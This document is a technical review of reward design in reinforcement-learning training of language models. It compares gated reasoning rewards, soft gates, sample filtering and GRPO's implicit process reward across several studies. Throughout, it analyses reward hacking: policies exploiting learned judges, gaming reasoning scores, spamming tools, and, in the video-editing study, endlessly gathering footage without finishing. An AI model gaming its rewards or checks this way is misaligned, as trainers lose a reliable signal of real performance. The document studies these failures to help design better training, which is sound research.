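ReCode did at least as well as GRPO on every benchmark. The LiveCodeBench percentages fit a test set of 41 easy and 53 medium problems, so the gains there are four easy problems and three medium ones. Those seven problems account for about two-thirds of the gain in the average. In mathematics, with the same scoring model, the average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0 to 51.5. MATH500 stayed at 83.0, Minerva Math rose from 34.2 to 38.2, and the model solved two more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

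These comparisons test the reasoning reward and the gate together. To test the gate alone, the researchers replaced c × t with q × t, where q is the share of tests that the program passes. A program that passes nine tests out of ten with a reasoning score of 0.9 then gets 0.81 for its reasoning. It still can't outrank a program that passes every test, which gets a full point for its result. Even so, the softer version scored consistently lower than ReCode on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 training steps.

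Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning scores for failed programs are unreliable and that the policy exploits them. Lower accuracy is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Reasoning scores that rise while the pass rate falls would be stronger evidence. GRPO's rescaling may also have contributed to the lower accuracy, because the reasoning scores help determine the whole update when all eight programs in a group fail. The full runs lasted 1,600 steps, so the comparison also doesn't show where the softer version would have ended.

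Even with a gate, a scoring model that judges reasoning poorly can harm training. When the researchers kept the gate but used Skywork-Reward, a model trained to score solutions rather than reasoning, the policy again did worse over 500 steps. Their own scoring model is not very accurate either. On 187 pairs of reasoning texts, it picked the better one 58.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

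The judge was surprisingly helpful given how weak it was. It may reward something useful that the 187 pairs don't measure, such as concise reasoning. Removing redundant steps was one of the improvements in its training data, and ReCode's answers on LiveCodeBench were 22 to 24 per cent shorter than GRPO's.

### How much of H²R's gain comes from the gate?

Each problem in H²R's dataset has three linked parts, and the model has to solve the last one. The prompt includes solutions to the first two parts as hints during training, but not at test time.

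Tu and colleagues compared their strict gate with a soft gate, which allows some reward for wrong answers, and with a plain weighted sum. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 45.65 per cent with the strict gate, 41.30 with the soft gate and 39.13 with the sum. The test set has only 46 problems, so the strict gate's lead amounts to two problems over the soft gate and three over the sum. With the plain sum, the judge gave 34.2 per cent of wrong answers a reasoning rating of at least 3.

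Another H²R experiment gives an estimate of the noise, though it wasn't designed to. H²R samples only two answers per problem. Under the standard GRPO formula, the better answer in a pair therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference in reward. Changing the base reward from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 keeps every pair in the same order, so it shouldn't affect any update. Yet the three settings scored 45.65, 42.75 and 42.03 per cent. If H²R used the standard formula, these gaps of up to 3.6 points are due to chance, and the 4.35-point difference between the strict and soft gates is only slightly larger.

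The reasoning reward may not have contributed much either. The researchers trained three other models with the same gated reward but with hints from unrelated problems.

| Base model | Plain GRPO | Gated reward, unrelated hints | Gated reward, relevant hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.67 | 10.87 | 19.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.57 | 21.74 | 34.78 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.88 | 32.61 | 47.82 |

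With unrelated hints, the models did about as well as with plain GRPO. Irrelevant text in the prompt could have hidden a small benefit, but most of H²R's improvement seems to come from the hints.

The published H-GRPO ablations change how the reasoning score works but keep the gate. The table shows percentage accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model. In the two-stage version, the model trains with a fixed step order before flexible matching begins.

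| Training | RoboSpatial | CV-Bench | EmbSpatial-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, format and answer only | 69.38 | 68.95 | 49.04 |
| H-GRPO without box overlap | 72.23 | 69.22 | 49.04 |
| H-GRPO | 70.81 | 69.33 | 51.51 |
| H-GRPO, two stages | 67.82 | 69.79 | 52.34 |

On RoboSpatial, the version with the most accurate answers had no reward for accurate boxes. The two-stage version placed its boxes better but answered less accurately than plain GRPO. A gate prevents the model from earning a reward for good boxes when its answer is wrong, but it can't ensure that better boxes lead to more right answers.

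Peh and colleagues also covered the image regions inside the two-stage model's boxes, and its accuracy fell by 11 to 20 points. The boxes therefore contain information the model needs. The drop is weaker evidence that the written reasoning matters, because questions about objects' positions are hard to answer by any method when the objects are hidden.

### Groups with no right answer

When every answer in a group is wrong, a strict gate gives no reward for reasoning, so the problem of sparse rewards returns. If ReCode's model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, about 66 per cent of its groups of eight will contain no passing program. At the same success rate, H²R's groups of two are more likely to contain only wrong answers. Even if the model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, both answers will be wrong in 49 per cent of groups.

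A designer can still reward reasoning only when the answer is right, but make right answers more common. H²R's hints do this, at least before training. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 21 per cent of the final parts without hints and about 30 per cent when given correct solutions to both earlier parts. At these average rates, the share of pairs with no right answer would fall from about 63 to 49 per cent.

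Another option is to give partial credit for the answer. Four failing programs that pass 6, 3, 0 and 0 tests out of ten could earn 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, which gives GRPO different rewards to compare without anyone scoring the reasoning. But the credit has to reflect real progress. A program that prints a constant may pass a few tests, and *MedAction* found that giving credit for diseases similar to the correct one led its model to settle on wrong diagnoses.

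### Right answers that don't deserve the bonus

A lucky guess also passes a strict gate. Before training ReCode, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write 50 solutions to each of 880 programming problems. GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning, and the researchers kept the 33,146 solutions whose code matched it.

| Reasoning | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27.2% |
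| Judged flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23.3% |

The judge considered the reasoning flawed for 62 per cent of the 8,184 passing programs. In a check of 100 cases, it agreed with two of the researchers 91 per cent of the time, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain most of that share. On these figures, the gate would open more often for flawed reasoning than for sound reasoning, and the reward would favour sound reasoning only if t was higher for it.

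Fan and colleagues cite the same data as evidence that reasoning quality and correct code are correlated, and report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. But the pass rates differ by only 3.9 points. The p-value is so small because the sample is large and the test treats many solutions to the same problem as independent.

A policy can also game the reasoning score on problems that it solves, so a less accurate policy can earn more reward than a more accurate one. Without the format reward, a ReCode policy that is right 80 per cent of the time with an average reasoning score of 0.3 earns 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.9 earns 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14. H²R's formula allows the same reversal, since 60 per cent accuracy with top ratings earns 0.60 and 80 per cent with the lowest ratings earns 0.56.

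The reasoning score matters most when every answer in a group is right, because it is then the only thing that separates them. Four passing programs with reasoning scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Fan and colleagues consider it a strength that their method can learn from such groups, whereas plain GRPO can't because every answer gets the same reward. This helps only if the differences in score reflect real differences in reasoning. Otherwise, the update makes a correct program less likely because of noise.

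ReCode's shorter answers suggest that its policy didn't pad the reasoning to raise its score. H²R's results are harder to interpret. On problems from two AIME competitions, its responses averaged 1,089 tokens, compared with 598 for plain GRPO, and contained more than twice as many markers such as step labels, but accuracy rose too. The model may have learned to reason more carefully, to imitate the hints, or to write in a style that o3-mini rates highly.

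Rewarding good reasoning only when the answer is right depends on an accurate answer checker. In one of ReCode's published examples, a program for recognising perfect squares doesn't handle negative numbers. It passes the basic tests and fails only the additional ones in MBPP+. If the training tests also left out negative numbers, the faulty program would pass and the model would be rewarded for the reasoning that produced it.

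Proofs are harder to check. In a random sample of 20 responses, o3-mini's verdict matched the human one in 19, but the sample is so small that the true agreement could be below 80 per cent. A checker's small error rate matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model is right 10 per cent of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Wrong answers then make up 0.045 / 0.145, or 31 per cent, of the answers that qualify for the reasoning reward.

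### Looser gates

A soft gate can increase the reasoning reward gradually as the answer improves. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends a correctness gate when the training reward rises but test results get worse. The book covers training on one or a few GPUs, and in one run the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Verma's gate is based on the SiLU or Swish function, x × σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the reference, and B is the total of the other rewards, a reward with this gate is

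R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B

| F1 | σ(F1) | Multiplier for the other rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.5 + 0.31B |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 + 0.73B |

The function σ makes little difference here, because it rises only from 0.50 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. Most of the effect comes from multiplying by F1, which sets the gate to zero when the answer has no overlap with the reference answer.

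This form suits tasks such as HyDRA's, where answers are rarely entirely right or wrong. In the earlier example, a nearly right reading of a woman's feelings earned 4.6 points, while a mostly wrong reading with well-cited evidence earned 6.8. Suppose we multiply every reward except accuracy by F1 × σ(F1), using the accuracy scores of 0.9 and 0.2 as F1. The totals become 4.2 and 1.5, so the better answer ranks first without any change to the weights.

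With the soft gate, however, the answer no longer has strict priority. If B can reach 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.61 that earns all the other rewards outranks a perfect answer that earns none of them.

For models that use tools, a designer could also reward good tool use when the final answer is wrong. A model that orders an ultrasound of our patient's swollen leg but still diagnoses pneumonia would then get some reward, which helps when no diagnosis in the group is right. This reward has to be hard to earn with pointless calls. Verma describes a search agent that spammed its tools when the reward didn't account for such behaviour.

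Tiered rewards limit the damage by keeping every bonus smaller than the gap between outcomes. In an invented driving task, the right manoeuvre earns 1, a wrong but safe one earns 0.5, and a dangerous one earns 0. A tool call, such as requesting a distance measurement, adds 0.05 to either kind of failure. A dangerous manoeuvre with a tool call earns only 0.05, so it can never outrank a safe one, but a policy might still exploit the bonus.

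That is true of single trajectories but not of policies. Suppose one policy is right 70 per cent of the time, always fails safely and never calls the tool. Its average reward is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.85. Another policy is right only 67 per cent of the time and also fails safely, but calls the tool whenever it fails. Its average reward is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.55, or about 0.852. A policy can therefore lose about three percentage points of accuracy without lowering its average reward.

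GRPO can make the problem worse. When every manoeuvre in a group is dangerous, its rescaling gives a small bonus as much effect as a large one. The bonus is much safer with Dr. GRPO, which preserves its size.

### Filtering samples instead of rewarding them

Process scores can also decide which answers to train on. PROF (Process Consistency Filter) keeps right answers with high process scores and wrong answers with low ones, then trains on them using the outcome reward. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward for an impressive argument, and a lucky guess with a low process score is removed.

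Suppose a group contains four right answers with reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. ReCode's formula gives the answer that scored 0.2 an advantage of −1.71, so the policy becomes less likely to write it. If that low score was a mistake and the solution is unusual but valid, the update discourages good reasoning. A filter would discard the answer without penalising it, so such mistakes would do less harm.

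Filtering also provides less training signal from the same group. The three remaining answers all have an outcome reward of 1, so their advantages are zero. Advantages are also zero when every answer is wrong. Filtering doesn't fully prevent gaming either, because in groups with both right and wrong answers, it keeps the right answers whose reasoning the scoring model scores higher.

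## When do intermediate rewards beat answer-only training, and for how long?

Intermediate rewards have to improve on answer-only training, which is simple and hard to exploit. A designer who rewards only the final answer has no reasoning scores to gate or filter. There is also a mathematical argument that GRPO gives some credit to individual steps even when it receives only outcome rewards.

### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

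*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. Its reward weighted correct answers and correct formatting equally. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek's researchers decided against using neural reward models for either steps or final answers in reasoning tasks, because they had observed that policies tend to exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. They also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the policy could discover.

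The R1 paper illustrates reward hacking with a training curve for a policy rewarded by a model that rated helpfulness. As the reward rose, the policy's performance on competitive programming problems fell. The researchers therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. The curve shows that a learned reward can damage reasoning, but it is indirect evidence about models that score individual reasoning steps.

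In training for reasoning, DeepSeek avoided learned judges but did use some intermediate rewards that a simple program can compute. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematical performance about the same, but slightly lowered programming performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the text was easier to read.

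### The process reward inside GRPO

Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. But if two answers begin with the same words, the update for those words depends on the sum of both answers' advantages. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this amounts to rewarding each shared opening separately.

Suppose the policy writes four diagnoses for the patient with chest pain. Two begin with the same sentence, which cites the normal electrocardiogram as evidence against a heart attack. One of these reaches the right diagnosis and has an advantage of 1.73, while the other concludes pneumonia and has −0.58, so the average for their shared sentence is about 0.58. The other two share an opening that attributes the pain to the heart, and both are wrong, so their opening gets −0.58. The update favours the first opening over the second, although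 no reward function scored either.

A process reward model could have produced the same update by scoring each opening with the average outcome of the answers that contain it. The first opening would get a score of 0.5 and the second 0. Subtracting the group's mean of 0.25 and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.433 gives the same advantages, 0.58 and −0.58.

The proof relies on identical tokens having the same probability when they follow identical text, so only the total of their advantages matters. It assumes that the loss gives every token in the group equal weight, instead of averaging within each answer first. It also assumes that the algorithm makes only one update from each batch of answers, so clipping has no effect. The first assumption matches the default in a widely used training library.

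Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems to find out how often answers share an opening. With six answers per group, 99.8 per cent of 6,700 groups contained some overlap that created a separate step reward, but two answers sharing only their first word can be enough for a group to count. The share of tokens in overlapping openings is more informative, and it rose as the model's validation score levelled off. The hidden process reward therefore covers less of the text while the policy is still trying different approaches than it does once the answers have become alike.

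This hidden reward can't replace every explicit one. It contains no information beyond the outcomes, so when all four diagnoses are wrong, every opening has an average of 0 and GRPO still provides no training signal. It also treats sentences with the same meaning but different wording as unrelated. After two answers diverge, each remaining token gets only its own answer's outcome, so a good sentence can still be penalized for a mistake in the last line.

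Sullivan and Koller also identify a problem with how GRPO weights shared openings. Suppose three of six answers share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so the update makes it less likely even though it led to the best answer. The update also counts the opening three times, once for each answer that contains it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it.

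In four comparisons on five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO changed average accuracy by +7.4, +3.5, +1.6 and −0.2 points relative to GRPO. The largest gain is partly due to a poor baseline, since GRPO had left that model 3.4 points worse than before training. The weighting also has some justification, because an opening that the policy uses often has more effect on its average reward. Removing the weight therefore changes what training optimizes.

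### A video-editing experiment

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested explicit process rewards on much longer tasks. They turned 49 films and their released trailers into four types of editing exercise. The model can view frames, analyse sound and run editing software. A turn is one request to the model, which may call several tools in response.

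| Task type | What the model must do | Average turns before training |
|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Pick the shots that the trailer used | 22.3 |
| Narrative Sequencing | Put shuffled shots in order | 15.3 |
| Rough Cut | Choose where each shot starts and ends | 21.8 |
| Fine Cut | Add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the video | 87.2 |

For the first two types, a program computes the outcome reward by comparing the result with the released trailer. Rough Cut combines a program's score with ratings from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut uses only Gemini's ratings.

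A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplies the process reward. It gives each turn +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or a substantial edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or persistent repetition. The training averages three such judgements. The advantage of turn t in attempt i is

A_i,t = A_i + λ × P_i,t

where A_i is the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome. P_i,t compares the turn's process score with the scores of other attempts at the same task and the same turn number, and divides by their standard deviation. Because this rescaling happens before the weighting, GRPO can't cancel λ as it can cancel the weights in a plain sum.

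Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 716 tasks for 50 updates, with eight attempts per task. One run used only the outcome reward and another kept λ at 0.5 throughout. A third kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it according to

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20) / 10)³

where u is the number of the update. The weight is already down to 0.0625 at update 25, and it stays at zero from update 30 onwards.

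The test set has 81 tasks from six other films. Each score is an average over four attempts at each task. The fixed-weight score for Narrative Sequencing is calculated from the other figures.

| Task type | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
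| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the process reward helped only on Fine Cut, and the model did worse overall than with outcome-only training. Reducing the weight produced the best overall score. Nearly nine-tenths of that score's lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, and outcome-only training did slightly better on Content Selection and Rough Cut.

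### Looking at more footage without finishing

The policy trained with a fixed weight kept gathering evidence and often didn't submit an edit. The next table shows averages per attempt on the test tasks and the share of attempts that hit a turn or text limit before finishing.

| | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
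| Images viewed | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Unfinished attempts | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The fixed-weight policy averaged 84.6 turns on Narrative Sequencing, compared with 32.3 for the outcome-only policy. On Content Selection, the fixed-weight policy scored 0.482, while choosing every shot would have scored 0.478. During training, its process reward kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell.

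Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspecting footage and reflecting on it helped at first, until the model did so much of both that it used up its budget. The formula may explain this, because another useful look at the footage can earn +1 while an honest closing message may earn 0. If seven attempts make a useful observation at turn 30 and the eighth finishes, the closing message has a process advantage of −2.47, which becomes −1.24 after applying the weight of 0.5. Even if the finished edit has an outcome advantage of +1, the closing message's total advantage is −0.24, so the update makes finishing at that point less likely.

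A designer could easily test this explanation by leaving the closing turn out of the process reward. If the policy then finished its edits, the designer could perhaps keep the process reward longer.

### Does task length explain who benefits?

Outcome-only training assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, so it should work less well when an attempt contains many good and bad decisions. To check this, Zhao and colleagues had the process judge label every turn in one set of the untrained model's attempts. The judge rated 16.7 per cent of turns positive and 35.8 per cent negative on Fine Cut, compared with 43 to 55 per cent positive and 9 to 12 per cent negative on the other three types. GRPO's hidden process reward probably helps little here, because attempts this long are likely to diverge long before they end.

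But Fine Cut differs from the other types in more than length. The untrained model scored lowest on it, and it is the only type without a program-based score. Its outcome and process rewards both come from Gemini models, which may share preferences about editing. Because only one type of task is long, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Fine Cut exercises with two, five and ten shots would test length more directly.

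Intermediate rewards can also help on short tasks. HyDRA's extra rewards helped on clips lasting a few seconds, although similar additions lowered AffectGPT-R1's score. SHAPE's progress rewards improved mathematical accuracy, but the model with the longest answers did not gain the most.

The evidence on tasks with several turns is also mixed. Rewarding well-chosen tests clearly helped in *MedAction*, but Zhao and colleagues cite Pu and colleagues (2026), who argue that outcome-only training can be enough for long interactive tasks if the policy explores widely. Intermediate rewards may be able to help more on longer tasks, but only if they measure something that leads to better results.

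More detailed feedback can be useless or even harmful. Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the policy a target for every token. They gave hints to a frozen copy of the original model and trained the policy, which didn't see the hints, to match the copy's token probabilities. The trained policy scored 0.277 when the hints were reference answers, about the same as the untrained model, and 0.044 when they were suggestions for each turn. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so they aren't a fair comparison with GRPO.

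### How long should the reward last?

The run with the reduced weight still benefited from the early process reward 20 updates after the weight reached zero. Its policy viewed about 50% more images than the outcome-only policy and wrote longer reasoning. This fits the idea that a policy can learn a useful habit from early process rewards, and that the outcome reward can then preserve the habit where the habit helps.

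Other results also suggest that which method looks better can depend on when in training they are compared. PURE's process rewards, used alone, sped up training but didn't produce a better final policy. In the three-action model from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, early progress could be followed by a shift to guessing.

Intermediate rewards can also come later in training. DeepSeek saved its preference-based rewards for the end, and HDPO phases in its diversity reward. DeepSeek's schedule and the reduced weight in the video study both limit how long the policy can learn to exploit a reward. The best time to use a reward probably depends on what it teaches. Learning to look at the footage helps from the start, but varied solutions are of little use before the model can solve the problem.

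Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surg-R1*, also remove an intermediate reward after early training. Their 7-billion-parameter model interprets images from operations in three levels. Level 1 identifies instruments and tissues, Level 2 describes how they interact, and Level 3 uses the result to judge, for example, the phase of the operation. The total reward is

r = λ_f [format] + λ_a [right answer] + λ_s ["Level 1" appears in the reasoning]

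where each condition in brackets equals 1 or 0. After the initial part of training, Jiang and colleagues set λ_s to zero so that the policy would concentrate on correct answers.

A model can very easily exploit the structure reward by writing "Level 1" and then ignoring the image. But removing the reward may have made little difference. The model had already imitated about 42,000 worked examples with the three levels, so nearly all its answers probably contained the phrase, and the reward would then have cancelled out of GRPO's advantages. Surg-R1 recognised the phases of gallbladder operations with 80.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.4 per cent for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but this gap reflects all of Surg-R1's surgical training data, so it is weak evidence about the structure reward.

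Gating may let a reasoning reward stay useful for longer. ReCode kept its gated reward at full weight throughout training and still outperformed plain GRPO at the end of training. But its tasks were short, so it isn't clear how a gated process reward would behave over 80 turns of editing.

The number of updates alone is also a poor guide to when a reward should end. The video study's 50 updates each used 16 tasks with eight attempts per task, or 6,400 attempts in total. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step with 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The fixed process reward caused harm within a few thousand attempts. This supports DeepSeek's concern about large-scale training, but the run with the reduced weight suggests that a learned process reward can be useful for a short time.

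### What a fair comparison needs

Runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute. Over the last ten updates of the video study, the outcome-only run averaged 43.8 turns per attempt and the reduced-weight run 60.7. At those lengths, the outcome-only run could have made 11 attempts per task in the same number of turns that the reduced-weight run used for eight. Process rewards also require compute for the judge, which reviews each block of ten turns three times, so an 80-turn attempt needs 24 judgements. A fair comparison would give the answer-only baseline the same total compute, including the judge's share, to use for more attempts or more updates.

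Each method also needs several training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once. They evaluated every policy four times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from training. Sullivan and Koller used five runs per setting in a toy task, where a small model had to find the best of 16 paths through a tree. In one setting, GRPO chose the best path 20 per cent of the time on average. One run that always chose it and four that never did would give the same average, so a single run could have shown a success rate of either 100 per cent or zero.

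Researchers should fix the schedule for an intermediate reward before the final comparison. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run's training curves, and they started the reduced-weight run from that run's model at update 20. This is a reasonable way to find a promising schedule, but testing the schedule requires new runs from the start of training. One of those runs should use a small constant weight, since the study compares the schedule only with constant weights of 0 and 0.5.

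Finally, the test should share no model or formula with the training reward. The video study keeps its process judge separate from its outcome judge, but it appears to use the same outcome formula and the same Gemini 3.1 Pro judge for both training and final scoring. Sharing them poses little risk for Content Selection, because a program compares the chosen shots with the trailer. For Fine Cut, a policy could improve its score by learning what Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highly, and most of the reduced-weight run's advantage comes from those tasks. Human editors could check this by comparing pairs of videos without knowing which policy made them, counting an unfinished edit as a loss.
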